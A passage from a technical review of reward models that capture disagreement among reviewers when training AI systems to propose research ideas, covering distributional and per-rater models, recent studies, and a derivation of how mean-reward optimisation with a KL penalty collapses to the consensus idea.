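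The labels fix the scale of a bell curve but don't ensure that a bell curve fits the scores, and this method fails on Idea B. Two of its five reviewers scored it above 4, and the same two scored it above 6, so both shares are 40%, z₁ equals z₂ and the formula divides by zero. No bell curve has 40% of its area above each of two different thresholds. A wider curve with a lower mean always comes closer, so training on these labels pushes the model toward an absurdly large spread.

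In a simulation with known means and spreads, Fang and colleagues' model recovered both, while the same model without the extra labels did not. The model with the labels still did clearly better even when they corrupted 40% of them. The simulated labels came from the same distribution of opinion as the comparisons, but in the experiments on real data they came from AI systems, either another reward model or a DeepSeek model that scored each answer on six criteria. The table shows how often models trained on MultiPref's chatbot answers chose the preferred answer on two benchmarks, one of which, PPE-P, consists of human preferences.

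| Model | RewardBench | PPE-P |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry | 72.6% | 60.4% |
| Mean and variance | 78.3% | 60.9% |
| Mean and variance with extra labels | 80.7–83.1% | 60.5–61.3% |
| The AI systems that supplied the labels | 81.7–93.1% | 57.6–66.5% |

The extra labels helped on RewardBench, but the AI systems that supplied them also do well on that benchmark, so the model may have learned some of their judgment. The gain on human preferences was less than half a point. Neither benchmark tests whether the predicted spread matches the spread among people. Each AI system also gave each answer only one score, which contains no information about how much human raters would differ.

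Developers of a research model could collect labels from reviewers, but they would have to keep each reviewer's label. This method needs labels in three bands. NIH has proposed three categories ("most competitive", "competitive" and "not discussed"), but it would assign them from the panel's average, so they wouldn't show how far apart the reviewers were.

### Sampling scores from a generative model

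Wang and colleagues' reward model generates scores using diffusion, the technique behind many image generators, so they don't have to choose a shape for the distribution. A frozen language model turns the text into a list of numbers, and a small network with about 12 million parameters learns to produce scores from that list.

In each training step, the system mixes a recorded score with random noise. The network receives the noisy score, the amount of noise and the representation of the text, and predicts the noise that was added. The loss is the squared difference between the predicted and actual noise. To generate a score, the network starts from pure noise and removes it gradually over ten steps. If the training data contained B's five scores, the early steps would move toward the average, because a very noisy score could have been either a 3 or a 7. As the noise decreased, the score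 would move toward one or the other. Repeating this 32 times would give a sample with two clusters.

When the data contain only comparisons, this design has the same identification problem, because there are no scores to add noise to. Wang and colleagues assign scores themselves, placing the preferred and rejected answers a fixed distance apart on either side of zero. This sets the scale by assumption, so they tested the predicted distributions with the version trained on ratings.

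For that test they used HelpSteer2, in which several people rated the same chatbot answers from 0 to 4. For helpfulness, ratings of the same answer differed by at least two points in 43% of cases. The main measure was the Wasserstein distance, the average amount the predicted ratings would have to move to match the human ones. It was 0.80 points for the diffusion model, compared with 1.03 when they predicted the same overall distribution for every answer. For correctness, the diffusion model was better by this measure (0.85 against 1.02) but slightly worse by the other two.

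These results show that the model learned something about individual answers, but an error of 0.8 on a five-level scale is large. Part of that error is unavoidable, because a few ratings per answer only roughly estimate the true distribution. None of the baselines predicted a separate bell curve for each answer, so the test doesn't show that the more flexible shape helped.

Wang and colleagues also checked whether the model predicted separate clusters where people were split. It did so for 38% of the answers whose helpfulness ratings were within a point of each other, 56% of those whose ratings differed by two points or more, and 63% of those with both high and low ratings. The trend is in the right direction. But ratings differed by two points or more in 43% of all cases, which implies that they differed this much in only 53% of the cases where the model predicted separate clusters. A developer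 who used the clusters to find contested ideas would get many false alarms. Zhang and colleagues' earlier models weren't reliable at this either.

### An ensemble that matches vote shares

To represent disagreement, Halpern and colleagues use several reward functions, each with its own ranking of all the items. The functions have weights that add up to 1. The ensemble is pairwise calibrated if, for every pair of items, the total weight of the functions that rank one item above the other equals the share of people who prefer that item.

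Four functions would do this for the running example. One, weighted 40%, ranks B first and D last, and another, also weighted 40%, ranks D first and B last. The other two, weighted 10% each, rank A first but order B and D in opposite ways. Together they give A 60% support against each of B and D, and an even split between B and D.

Training needs only the vote shares, so reviewers can stay anonymous. The first model learns to predict the share of people who prefer each item in a pair, with squared error as its loss. The method then subtracts the ensemble's prediction from the actual share for each pair, trains the next model on the difference, and readjusts all the weights. The pairs that the earlier models got most wrong therefore have the most influence on each new model's training.

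Halpern and colleagues proved that the average squared error of an ensemble of k functions can be as low as 1/(4k), so five functions can be enough to reach 0.05. The proof draws k annotators at random and uses their preferences as the functions, so it shows that a good ensemble exists but doesn't give a practical way to find it. Finding a perfectly calibrated ensemble is computationally intractable in general, and the stepwise method is a heuristic.

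They tested the method on four datasets, one of which used the scores of ten reward models in place of human votes. On new prompts, ensembles of two to four models had a lower squared error than any single reward function that always picks the same winner for a pair. This standard is fairly easy to beat. On a 60–40 pair, the best such function predicts the majority's choice with 100% probability and has a squared error of 0.16, while a model that always predicts 50% has an error of only 0.01. The result matters more for choosing items than for predicting preferences, since a policy trained on one reward function will favour the same item every time.

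The functions in an ensemble may not correspond to real groups of reviewers. A panel for which A is the most divisive idea would produce the same vote shares (see the section on averaging), so an ensemble that described that panel would be equally well calibrated.

Halpern and colleagues also show that a developer can remove functions that disagree strongly with the population from the ensemble while keeping it fairly well calibrated. This could filter out extreme views for a chatbot, but in a reward model for research it could remove the views of a small school of thought that consistently disagrees with the rest of the field. Many heterodox judgments would come from such schools.

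### Disagreement and the model's own uncertainty

A model may predict a wide range of scores for an idea because reviewers would disagree about it, or because the model was trained on too few similar ideas to estimate reviewers' scores well. More training data reduces the second kind of uncertainty but not the first. Siththaranjan and colleagues designed their method to measure only disagreement and other hidden influences on ratings, and note that the spread it predicts can stay above zero even with unlimited data.

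A reward model's predicted spread can reflect the model's uncertainty as well as disagreement among people. Wang and colleagues tested their model on tasks with objectively correct answers and let it skip the 30% of questions where its choice was least certain. Its score for picking the best answer to mathematics problems rose from 50.8 to 57.0. Since the correct answer to a mathematics problem isn't a matter of opinion, a wide or overlapping spread partly reflected the model's difficulty in judging the answers. If such a model predicts a wide spread for a research idea, the idea may be contested or merely unfamiliar to the model.

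One review per idea isn't enough to distinguish a prediction error from disagreement among reviewers. If a model predicts a mean score of 5 and the only reviewer gives a 3, the model may be wrong about the idea, or the reviewer may be unusually critical. If a second reviewer gives a 7, the prediction looks right and the reviewers disagree. If the second also gives a 3, the prediction was probably too high.

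With two independent reviews for each of many ideas, a developer can calculate how much of the prediction error comes from disagreement among reviewers and how much from the model. Half the average squared difference between two reviews of the same idea estimates the variance among reviewers, without using the model. If this variance is 1.8, and the model's predicted mean has an average squared error of 3.0 against individual reviews of new ideas, the remaining 1.2 is the model's own error. This works only if the reviewers haven't seen each other's scores, because discussion would make the variance estimate too small.

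Two reviews per idea are enough to estimate an average over many ideas, but not to tell whether reviewers disagree about a particular idea. If 40% of all reviewers prefer one idea to another, the share on a panel of four typically differs from that figure by about 24 percentage points. If only one reviewer in five would love an idea, a panel of four has a 41% chance of including no such reviewer, and a panel of ten has an 11% chance.

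A developer could therefore train on many ideas with two or three reviews each and test on a smaller set with ten or more. Forscher and colleagues sent 48 NIH proposals to about 26 reviewers each, which is the right structure for such a test, although the set is small and NIH eventually funded all of the proposals.

### Dissent without the dissenters

If a reward model correctly predicts a 60% chance that a reviewer gives idea B a 3 and a 40% chance of a 7, a developer can see that B has strong supporters and look for other ideas like it. An average of 4.6 would not show this. The developer still has to choose how to use the prediction in training, and using only its mean would discard this information.

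The prediction doesn't show who the supporters are. Suppose the same five reviewers score ten ideas, and each idea gets two 7s and three 3s. The same two people may have given all the 7s, perhaps because they believe in a method that the other three reject. Or a different pair may have given the 7s each time. The predicted distributions are the same in both cases, although only the first suggests a shared, lasting point of view. The developer also can't check whether a supporter's earlier enthusiasm was justified, or give less weight to someone who gives 7s carelessly.

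Ignoring reviewers' identities can also distort the predicted spread. Suppose idea E resembles B but is slightly worse, and the reviewers who gave B 7, 7, 3, 3 and 3 give E 6, 6, 2, 2 and 2. All five prefer B. But a categorical model draws the two ideas' scores independently, as if different people had reviewed them, so it sometimes compares a sceptic's 3 for B with an enthusiast's 6 for E. Even with the correct distribution for each idea, it gives B only a 76% chance of winning. If the developer trains it on comparisons, it can fit the unanimous preference better by narrowing both spreads, which makes it underestimate how much reviewers disagree about each idea.

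## Reward models that learn each reviewer separately

A per-rater reward model predicts how a particular reviewer would score an idea. For ideas B and E, it could learn that all five reviewers give B one point more than E, so it would predict that B wins every comparison. It could also show whether the same two people keep giving the 7s. But the developer has to record who gave each score, and each reviewer must give enough scores for the model to learn from.

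### Sharing data between reviewers

The simplest method is to train one model per reviewer on that reviewer's scores alone, but this wastes data. *Dealing with Disagreements* (Mostafazadeh Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran, 2021) compared this method with others on 27,665 social media posts that 18 annotators had labeled as hate speech or not. Models were rated by F1 score, which combines the share of hateful posts a model catches with the share of the posts it flags that are hateful, and has a maximum of 100. At predicting the majority's label, a model trained on majority labels scored 57.3, while 18 separate models that voted on each post scored 53.5.

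In the best design, which scored 59.5, all annotators share one language model that turns a post into a list of numbers. Each annotator also has a small output layer that turns those numbers into a verdict. The shared model learns from every label, while each output layer learns only from its own annotator's labels.

Even this design needs a lot of data per person, and few peer reviewers will ever write even 1,000 reviews. The 18 annotators had labelled about 4,800 posts each on average. On a second dataset, about emotions, the shared design beat majority labels for only two of six emotions when it covered all 82 annotators. It beat them for four when Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues kept only the 53 annotators with more than 1,000 labels each, although the margins of error largely overlapped.

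*Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) used much less data per person. Its 17,280 participants rated the toxicity of online comments from 0 to 4, and most rated only about 20 comments each. The model learns a list of numbers for each person and for each demographic group, as a film recommendation system does for its users. Its predictions of individual ratings were off by 0.61 points on average, compared with 0.81 for a version that used only people's groups and 0.90 for a model that used no information about the rater. About 70% of the improvement therefore came from information about the individual. Some of that may reflect how harshly each person rates in general, since Gordon and colleagues cite earlier work in which a simple offset for each person made toxicity predictions far more accurate.

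The developer then specifies what kinds of people should sit on a "jury", and the system predicts how they would vote. Gordon and colleagues asked online moderators to choose juries of 12, and these juries changed 14% of the verdicts. A research funder could similarly reserve seats for theorists, experimentalists or people from neighbouring fields.

Other designs can add a new reviewer without retraining the main model. In *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024) train a network to infer a hidden profile, again a list of numbers, from a few of one person's comparisons. The reward model then scores each item using its text and the profile. Training maximizes the probability of the person's choices, with a penalty for profiles that stray far from a common starting distribution. The network returns a range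 of possible profiles, which can be wider for someone who has made few choices.

Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *LoRe*, assume that every person's taste is a mixture of a few shared reward functions:

reward for person i = w_i1 × R_1 + w_i2 × R_2 + … + w_iB × R_B

The weights are never negative and add up to 1. Training fits the shared functions R to everyone's comparisons, so a new person's comparisons are needed only to determine that person's weights.

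Suppose this method had learned two functions from the running example. The first scores ideas A, B and D at 5, 7 and 2.5, as reviewers 1 and 2 do on average, and the second scores them at 5, 3 and 7, as reviewers 4 and 5 do. Reviewer 3 gave 5, 3 and 3, which no mixture of the two can match. Weights of 0.47 and 0.53 put A first, but with scores of about 5, 4.9 and 4.9, so reviewer 3's two-point preference for A shrinks to a tenth of a point. A third function would help, but the method could learn it only if some reviewer's scores reflected it.

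Gordon and colleagues warn that their own system, like any method that fills gaps in one person's data with other people's, may group similar people together and erase unusual views. The risk is greatest for reviewers who resemble nobody else in the data, and many unorthodox judgments come from them.

*Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) trains one model for each cluster of annotators who tend to agree. On several subjective labelling tasks, this did better than training on majority labels or training one model per annotator. The method suits data with few ratings per person, but it groups a lone dissenter with annotators they disagree with.

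### Two researchers and 2,000 ideas

Gu and colleagues applied the per-rater approach to research taste in November 2026, with far more ratings per person than most reviewers could supply. They collected 400 requests that people had sent to a research assistant, such as one for ideas on how to synthesise environments for training AI agents. Five language models each wrote one idea per request. Two PhD researchers and three AI models (GPT-5.6 Terra, Gemini 3.7 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5) rated all 2,000 ideas.

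Gu and colleagues then trained five reward models, one for each rater, from the same 27-billion-parameter language model. The training loss depends mostly on how a rater ranked the ideas for the same request, with a smaller term for the ratings themselves, so a rater's general harshness has little effect. They trained the models on 320 of the requests and tested them on pairs of ideas from the other 80. The table shows how often each reward model picked the idea that a PhD researcher had rated higher.

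| Reward model trained on ratings by | PhD researcher 1's preferences | PhD researcher 2's preferences |
|---|---|---|
| The same researcher | 76.6% | 80.0% |
| The other PhD researcher | 74.7% | 74.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 67.1% | 62.0% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 60.5% | 53.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 54.4% | 45.8% |

The model trained on a researcher's own ratings predicted that researcher best, but a model trained on the other's ratings came close, achieving 93% of the learnable improvement over guessing (50% accuracy) for researcher 1 and 82% for researcher 2. So most of what these models learned was taste that the two researchers shared. Some of that shared taste may be very basic. The ideas came from five models, ranging from a small open model to GPT-5.6 Sol, and both researchers may simply have preferred the stronger models' ideas.

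The 1.9-point advantage for researcher 1 may not be real, while the 5.3-point advantage for researcher 2 is more convincing. Gu and colleagues give no margin of error for the human comparisons, but the margin was about 3 points either way for two similar comparisons between AI raters. They also used the same 80 requests to choose which version of each reward model to keep and to measure its accuracy. This favours the matched model, because they chose its version partly for how well it predicted the same preferences it was tested on.

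The models trained on AI ratings did much worse, and one did worse than guessing. Replacing researcher 2 with researcher 1 would lower accuracy by about 5 points, while replacing researcher 2 with an AI rater would lower it by 18 to 34. Differences in taste probably explain only part of this. The AI raters scored novelty, feasibility and other qualities separately, while the researchers gave one overall rating, and the reward models trained on AI ratings were also given a literature review that the others weren't. Gemini and Haiku rated under the same conditions, and the reward model trained on each one's ratings predicted the other's preferences more than 90% of the time.

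Gu and colleagues also trained a policy for each rater and tested it on new requests. Researcher 1 preferred the policy's idea to one by GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025, in 19 of 30 pairs, and researcher 2 in 17 of 30. The combined count is 36 of 60. Coin flips would produce a split at least this uneven about one time in six.

A policy could beat GPT-4.1 by writing better ideas in general, without having learned one person's taste. A more direct test is whether researchers prefer their own policy's ideas to those of a colleague's policy. Gu and colleagues ran this test with the AI raters but not with the two people. The AI raters preferred their own policies' ideas in 63–97% of comparisons.

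The policy's reward also includes a large component that is the same for every researcher. An AI judge scores each idea from 0 to 4 on faithfulness to the literature, novelty, feasibility, significance and coherence, and each missing point subtracts 0.25 from the reward. Suppose the reward model predicts that a researcher would give an idea the top rating of 2, but the judge gives it 1 for feasibility, 1 for significance and 4 for everything else. Its reward falls to 0.5. An idea with a predicted rating of 1 and no deductions gets a reward of 1, so the policy learns to write ideas of that kind instead. If a researcher's unusual taste consists of finding significance where others don't, the deductions would cancel much of its effect on the reward.

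These shared deductions seem to matter more than the personal part. GPT-5.6 Terra chose ideas from its full system over ideas from a version without the quality judge in 69 of 76 comparisons. It chose the full system's ideas over those from a version without the reward model trained on its own ratings in 51 of 76.

### Seven quantum researchers and 15 comparisons each

In October 2026, Fan and colleagues tried to learn a researcher's taste from only 15 comparisons. To reduce how much they had to learn, they started with a model of the whole field's taste and adjusted it for each person.

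A language model first scores every proposal from 0 to 3 on the six shared criteria, such as novelty and generality. For two proposals, the system multiplies each difference in score by a weight and adds up the results:

preference for the first proposal = sum of (weight × difference in score) + adjustments from rules

Suppose the first proposal scores 3 for novelty and 1 for generality, the second scores 1 and 3, and their other scores are equal. If the field's weights are 0.4 for novelty and 0.5 for generality, the weighted sum of the score differences (first minus second) is 0.8 − 1.0 = −0.2, so the system predicts that researchers prefer the second. If one researcher's choices raise their novelty weight to 0.7, the sum becomes +0.4 and the system predicts that they prefer the first. The rules handle preferences that fixed weights can't represent, such as liking complicated methods only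 in certain kinds of proposal.

The field's weights come from the judgments of three AI models, not from a survey of the field. The models used evidence about what happened later, including citations and follow-up work, to judge which of two proposals was preferable for the research community. An AI "teacher" with access to such evidence also revised the scoring instructions and the field-wide rules whenever the system made mistakes. At test time, the system is given only what was available when the proposal was written.

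To personalise the model, Fan and colleagues refit the weights to a researcher's choices in 15 comparisons, and add personal rules only if errors remain. A new rule has to apply to at least five of the 15 comparisons, correct at least one wrong prediction and make no correct prediction wrong. This protects against rules that fit chance patterns, but it also excludes any preference that shows up in fewer than five comparisons, however strongly the researcher holds it.

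Seven researchers in quantum algorithms each compared 15 pairs of proposals for training and 10 for testing. A prediction counts as correct only if it stays the same when the two proposals swap places, and choices the researchers made more confidently count for more. The table compares the system with some of the other personalisation methods Fan and colleagues tested. FSPO is a small language model that reads some of the researcher's earlier choices as examples, and CIPHER writes notes about those choices for a larger model to use.

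| Method | Score |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 with the 15 comparisons in its prompt | 0.479 |
| CIPHER | 0.524 |
| LoRe | 0.595 |
| Variational preference learning | 0.629 |
| FSPO | 0.642 |
| Field-wide model, no personal data | 0.680 |
| Field-wide model with personal weights | 0.679 |
| Field-wide model with personal weights and rules | 0.693 |

The full system and the field-wide model both beat every other method, though the field-wide model uses no data about the researcher. Nearly all of the system's lead over the other methods therefore comes from its starting point, the field-wide model. Personal weights added nothing on average, and personal rules raised the score from 0.679 to 0.693. The system's total gain over the field-wide model is 0.013, or about one of the 70 test comparisons. If the two models disagreed about one comparison in five, the test would need roughly 4,500 comparisons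 for a gain that small to exceed the margin of error.

The comparison also puts the other methods at a disadvantage. Fan and colleagues ran LoRe and variational preference learning on text representations from GPT-2, a small model from 2019, while their own system used GPT-5.5. The scoring rule also penalises a prompted model for changing its answer when the proposals swap places, which can't happen with a formula based on score differences.

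Personalisation helped more when the starting point was weaker. With a smaller language model, the score rose from 0.538 without personal data to 0.613 after 15 comparisons. The rise wasn't steady. The score reached 0.648 after 13 comparisons and dropped to 0.599 after 14, so one more comparison could change it by about 5 points.

The averages hide large differences between people. Two of the researchers, whom Fan and colleagues call U04 and U05, judged the same ten pairs and made opposite choices on five. The field-wide model makes the same prediction for both, so it must be wrong about one of them on each of those five pairs. Its prediction matched U05's choice on four. Personal weights predicted both researchers' choices correctly on one of the five, and adding rules raised this to three. Over all ten pairs, the number of correct predictions rose from four to eight for U04 but fell from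 seven to six for U05.

A supporter of per-rater models would hope to see this, because the researcher whose taste was further from the field's gained more. But Fan and colleagues chose these two researchers as an illustration, and random guesses would match both of them on three or more of the five pairs about 10% of the time. The two researchers' models together gained three correct predictions, while the average over all seven rose by only about one in 70. The models for the other five researchers must therefore have become slightly worse overall, unless the gains were mostly on choices that U04 made with little confidence.

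Fan and colleagues also put the system into a tool that 20 researchers from several fields used to explore proposals. When the system and a prompted GPT-5.5 ranked different proposals higher, users engaged more with the system's choice 68% of the time, excluding ties. The study didn't compare the system with the field-wide model alone, so this doesn't show that the personal part made the difference.

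### Stable tastes and enough data

The argument for training on each reviewer separately has these steps:

1. Reviewers have stable tastes, so their past judgments help predict their future ones.
2. Developers can get enough judgments from each reviewer to learn that taste.
3. Some tastes that most of the field doesn't share are worth keeping.
4. Merging reviewers' judgments loses those tastes, so developers should model reviewers separately.

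The evidence for the first premise is moderate. *Judges matter more than papers in post-publication research assessment* (2026) studied H1 Connect, a service on which experts rate published papers, and found that the judge's identity explained more of the variance in ratings than the paper did. But judges who differ only in harshness could produce this result, and harshness doesn't affect which of two ideas a reviewer prefers. The 3.1% share of disagreement attributed to reviewers in the Norwegian data doesn't count against stable tastes, because it measured something else.

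Differences in how reviewers weigh criteria suit a per-rater model better. *Learning What Evaluators Value* (2026) fits a community-wide rule for weighing criteria, much as Noothigattu and colleagues did, and treats the gap between a review's rating and the rating the rule gives as a bias. Fan and colleagues treat much the same gap as taste and try to learn it. *Learning What Evaluators Value* also notes that a reviewer's preferences can vary with context. A per-rater model can learn only the gaps that recur across a reviewer's reviews.

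In Gu and colleagues' study, researcher 2's own model beat the colleague's by 5.3 points, which suggests that at least one person had a distinct taste that carried over to new requests. Neither study collected repeat judgments months later, so neither measures how long such tastes last. Without them, we also can't tell how many of the five disagreements between U04 and U05 reflect lasting differences and how many were close calls that either person might have decided differently on another day.

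The second premise is weaker. About 1,600 ratings per person gave an advantage of 2 to 5 points over a model trained on another person's ratings, and 15 comparisons gave an advantage of about 1 point over a model not trained on any particular person. Collecting thousands of ratings from a few volunteers would be possible but slow. 2,000 ratings would take 67 hours at two minutes per idea, and more than 300 hours at the roughly ten minutes that each proposal got in the TASTE benchmark.

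Ordinary peer review produces much less data from each reviewer. Reviewers in Boudreau and colleagues' grant competition scored 15 proposals each, an unusually high number, and those who re-reviewed NIH proposals for Forscher and colleagues averaged about three. The most active user of Fan and colleagues' exploration tool gave at most 12 preferences, even though giving feedback was part of using the tool.

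When personal data is this scarce, most predictions depend on the starting model. Fan and colleagues replaced their field-wide model with others and repeated the same personal training. The final score was 0.644 when they started from a small version of Tong and colleagues' citation-trained Scientific Judge, and 0.583 when they started from a general-purpose judge. The choice of starting model changed the score by up to 0.11, about eight times as much as the personal data did. A "personal" model for a reviewer with unorthodox views will therefore mostly predict the consensus view until that reviewer has supplied enough data showing where they disagree.

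Neither study provides evidence for the third premise. Both test whether a model matches a researcher's preferences, and nobody has carried out the ideas to see whether those preferences were good. The evidence on contested ideas and later success also applies here, but it is weak.

### Prejudice, privacy and the choice of reviewers

A model that learns a reviewer's taste also learns that reviewer's prejudices. If a reviewer marks down proposals that rely on surveys, the model will too, and more consistently, because its scores don't vary with mood. On a panel, a colleague could object, but a policy trained on the model would stop proposing surveys.

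Fan and colleagues' system makes this easier to notice because its weights and rules are explicit. The reviewer could read a rule against surveys and defend or delete it. Gu and colleagues' reward models store taste in the adjusted parameters of a large language model, where nobody can read it directly.

Privacy is a more practical obstacle. Peer review usually promises reviewers anonymity, but a per-rater model needs at least a lasting identifier that links each reviewer's reviews. Fan and colleagues use pseudonyms, but in a specialised field with few reviewers, colleagues may recognise someone from a list of their choices. Applicants could also misuse a model of a known reviewer by revising a proposal until the model scored it highly, and an official could use such models to send a proposal to the reviewers most likely to reject it. Separately, researchers may not want to send unpublished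 ideas to an outside company. Gu and colleagues address this concern with a policy small enough to run on a researcher's own hardware.

Developers also have to decide whose taste to model. Gu and colleagues' 400 requests covered ten broad areas, including life sciences, economics and law, so their two researchers must have rated many ideas well outside their own fields. That matters little if each of them uses only their own policy. If many researchers each used a policy trained on their own taste, the field would keep some of the variety that Kuhn valued, although each person would mostly see ideas of the kind they already liked. If a company offered everyone a policy trained on the same two people, those two people's tastes would influence far more decisions than they could have made themselves.

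Jury learning makes the choice of reviewers explicit, so other people can inspect and dispute it. But a funder can still choose jurors who share its priorities. A dissenter on the jury may also have little influence, because Gordon and colleagues average the jurors' predicted scores.

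## Why optimising the mean of a distributional reward reproduces consensus

A developer who predicts each reviewer's scores separately still has to give the policy one reward per idea. The obvious choice is the average of the predicted scores, and Gordon and colleagues combine their jurors' ratings the same way. A policy trained on that average gets no other information about the reviewers, and with a weak KL penalty it writes little besides the idea with the highest average.

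### The derivation

Write π(x) for the probability that the policy proposes idea x in answer to a given request, π_ref(x) for the starting model's probability of proposing it, and r_i(x) for reviewer i's score. If every reviewer counts equally, training maximises

J(π) = Σ π(x) × [average over i of r_i(x)] − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where Σ adds up over all ideas. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, use this objective for a population with several types of user. It contains one average over the policy's ideas and another over reviewers, and their order makes no difference. We can work out how well the policy's ideas please each reviewer and then average over reviewers, or work out each idea's mean score m(x) and then average over ideas. The total is the same, so

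J(π) = Σ π(x) × [m(x) − β × log(π(x) / π_ref(x))]

The individual scores no longer appear. To find the best policy, define

π*(x) = π_ref(x) × exp(m(x)/β) / Z

where Z is the sum of π_ref(x) × exp(m(x)/β) over all ideas, so that the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives m(x) = β × log(π*(x)/π_ref(x)) + β × log Z. When we put this into the objective, π_ref cancels and leaves

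J(π) = β × log Z − β × KL(π ‖ π*)

The policy can't change the first term. The KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the best policy is π*. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) gives the same proof for a single reward function.

For a distributional reward model, m(x) is the mean of the predicted distribution, so two models that predict the same means but different spreads train the same policy. Idea B, with scores of 7, 7, 3, 3 and 3, gets the same reward as an idea that all five reviewers score 4.6. The same is true of per-rater models if the developer averages their predictions. Drawing a random score from the predicted distribution each time doesn't change this. B would sometimes get a 7 and sometimes a 3, but over many training steps the policy would respond to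 the average of 4.6.

### The running example

Suppose the starting model is equally likely to propose A, B and D, whose mean scores are 5.0, 4.6 and 4.4. At β = 0.1, the exponents m(x)/β are 50, 46 and 44. B's weight relative to A's is exp(−4), or 0.018, and D's is exp(−6), or 0.0025. After dividing by the total, the optimised model proposes A 98.0% of the time, B 1.8% and D 0.2%, although only one reviewer in five ranks A first.

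The table also shows the policy that results from the pooled Bradley–Terry rewards, which are 0.41 for A and 0 for the other two.

| Reward | β | A | B | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean score | 1 | 45.1% | 30.2% | 24.7% |
| Mean score | 0.5 | 57.1% | 25.7% | 17.2% |
| Mean score | 0.1 | 98.0% | 1.8% | 0.2% |
| Pooled comparisons | 1 | 42.9% | 28.6% | 28.6% |
| Pooled comparisons | 0.5 | 52.9% | 23.5% | 23.5% |
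| Pooled comparisons | 0.1 | 96.6% | 1.7% | 1.7% |

B and D nearly disappear, but this raises the average score of the policy's ideas by only about a third of a point on a seven-point scale, from 4.67 under the starting model to 4.99 at β = 0.1.

These percentages depend on the scale of the scores as much as on β, because only the ratio m(x)/β enters the formula. If the developer rescaled the seven-point scores to run from 0 to 1, the same β of 0.1 would give A only 53%. So a developer who reports β without the scale of the rewards hasn't said how strong the penalty is.

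The same per-rater models would produce a mix of ideas if the developer combined them after policy training instead of before it. Suppose the developer trained a separate policy on each reviewer's scores at β = 0.1 and chose one of the five at random for each request. Reviewers 1 and 2 would get a policy that almost always writes B, reviewer 3 one that writes A, and reviewers 4 and 5 one that writes D. Overall, 20% of the ideas would be like A, 40% like B and 40% like D. Halpern and colleagues suggest this kind of sampling for their ensembles.

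### Vote shares and preference collapse

Pooled comparisons have a natural standard to test the policy against, the reviewers' own votes, which split 60 to 40 between A and B. At β = 1 the policy writes A and B in exactly that ratio (42.9 to 28.6). At any lower β it exaggerates the majority, because with equal starting probabilities

policy's odds of A over B = (reviewers' odds of A over B)^(1/β)

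At β = 0.1, odds of 1.5 to 1 become 1.5¹⁰, or about 58 to 1. The next table shows how often the policy chooses the majority's preferred idea when there are two.

| Reviewers in the majority | β = 1 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 51% | 52% | 60% | 98% |
| 60% | 60% | 69% | 98% | over 99.9% |
| 70% | 70% | 84% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

Xiao and colleagues use "preference collapse" for the extreme case, in which the model practically ignores minority preferences. They point out that with no penalty, a 51% majority is enough for the policy to give the majority's answer every time. They also calculate that at β = 0.1, any preference above 70% in the reward model becomes more than 99% in the policy. By the formula above, a majority of just over 61% is enough to produce that result.

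But their main concern is the starting model. Even at β = 1, the policy matches the vote only if the starting model was equally likely to write both answers. If it wrote A nine times as often as B, the policy's odds would be 9 × 1.5 = 13.5 to 1, or 93% for A. Xiao and colleagues sampled pairs of answers from two small language models and found that the model usually put nearly all the relative probability on one answer, while the reward model's preferences were much more even. They suspect that this is partly due to length, since a text's probability is a product over its words and shrinks as the text gets longer.

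That finding concerns particular texts, and a research idea can be worded in many ways. Two write-ups of the same idea may have very different probabilities without the model favouring one idea over another. Still, a starting model trained on the existing literature probably does write conventional ideas more often, and the formula multiplies that tendency by the reviewers' preferences.

In their experiments, Xiao and colleagues treat the reward divided by β as the true reward, so the preferences that the policy is supposed to match become more extreme as β falls. The experiments therefore don't test amplification at low β. Xiao and colleagues justify this choice by noting that learned rewards are often miscalibrated, in which case β can correct them. For example, if a reward model trained on majority labels exaggerates a 60–40 split, a β above 1 would bring the policy closer to the real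 vote. The right β therefore depends on the reward model's errors, and a developer can check it only against recorded vote shares.

### Whether the KL penalty is to blame

Researchers disagree about the cause of this loss of diversity. Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, attribute it to the KL penalty, which they say makes models give too much weight to majority opinions. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes it to maximising average reward. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that the KL penalty prevents collapse, in the sense that every option the starting model could produce keeps some probability.

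These claims are compatible. Without the penalty, the policy in the running example would write A 100% of the time. With the penalty at β = 0.1, it writes A 98% of the time and D 0.2% of the time. The penalty therefore reduces collapse, but the policy is still of little use to anyone who wants ideas like D.

The complaint by Slocum and colleagues concerns what the penalty combines. It can be split into two parts:

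−KL(π ‖ π_ref) = entropy of π + average of log π_ref(x)

The first part rewards variety, and the second rewards ideas that the starting model was likely to write. One coefficient, β, controls both, so a developer can't increase the reward for variety without also increasing the reward for resembling the starting model. As β grows, the policy moves toward what the starting model tended to write, which may be unrelated to what any minority of reviewers thinks. Slocum and colleagues propose giving each part its own coefficient.

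*KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) uses the formula to argue that collapse is often the correct solution to the problem developers set, and would occur even with perfect training and unlimited computing power. At β = 0.001, a value the paper describes as common, an answer whose reward is 0.1 higher becomes about 10⁴³ times as likely as its rival. The paper also shows that equal rewards don't lead to equal probabilities. If reviewers rate a familiar idea and a strange one equally, and the starting model writes the familiar one 20 times as often, the best policy keeps that ratio whatever β is.

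A higher reward can outweigh a low starting probability only if the reward gap is large enough for the chosen β. In the running example at β = 0.1, A's 0.4-point lead over B just offsets a starting model that writes B 55 times as often as A. At β = 1, the same lead offsets a ratio of only 1.5.

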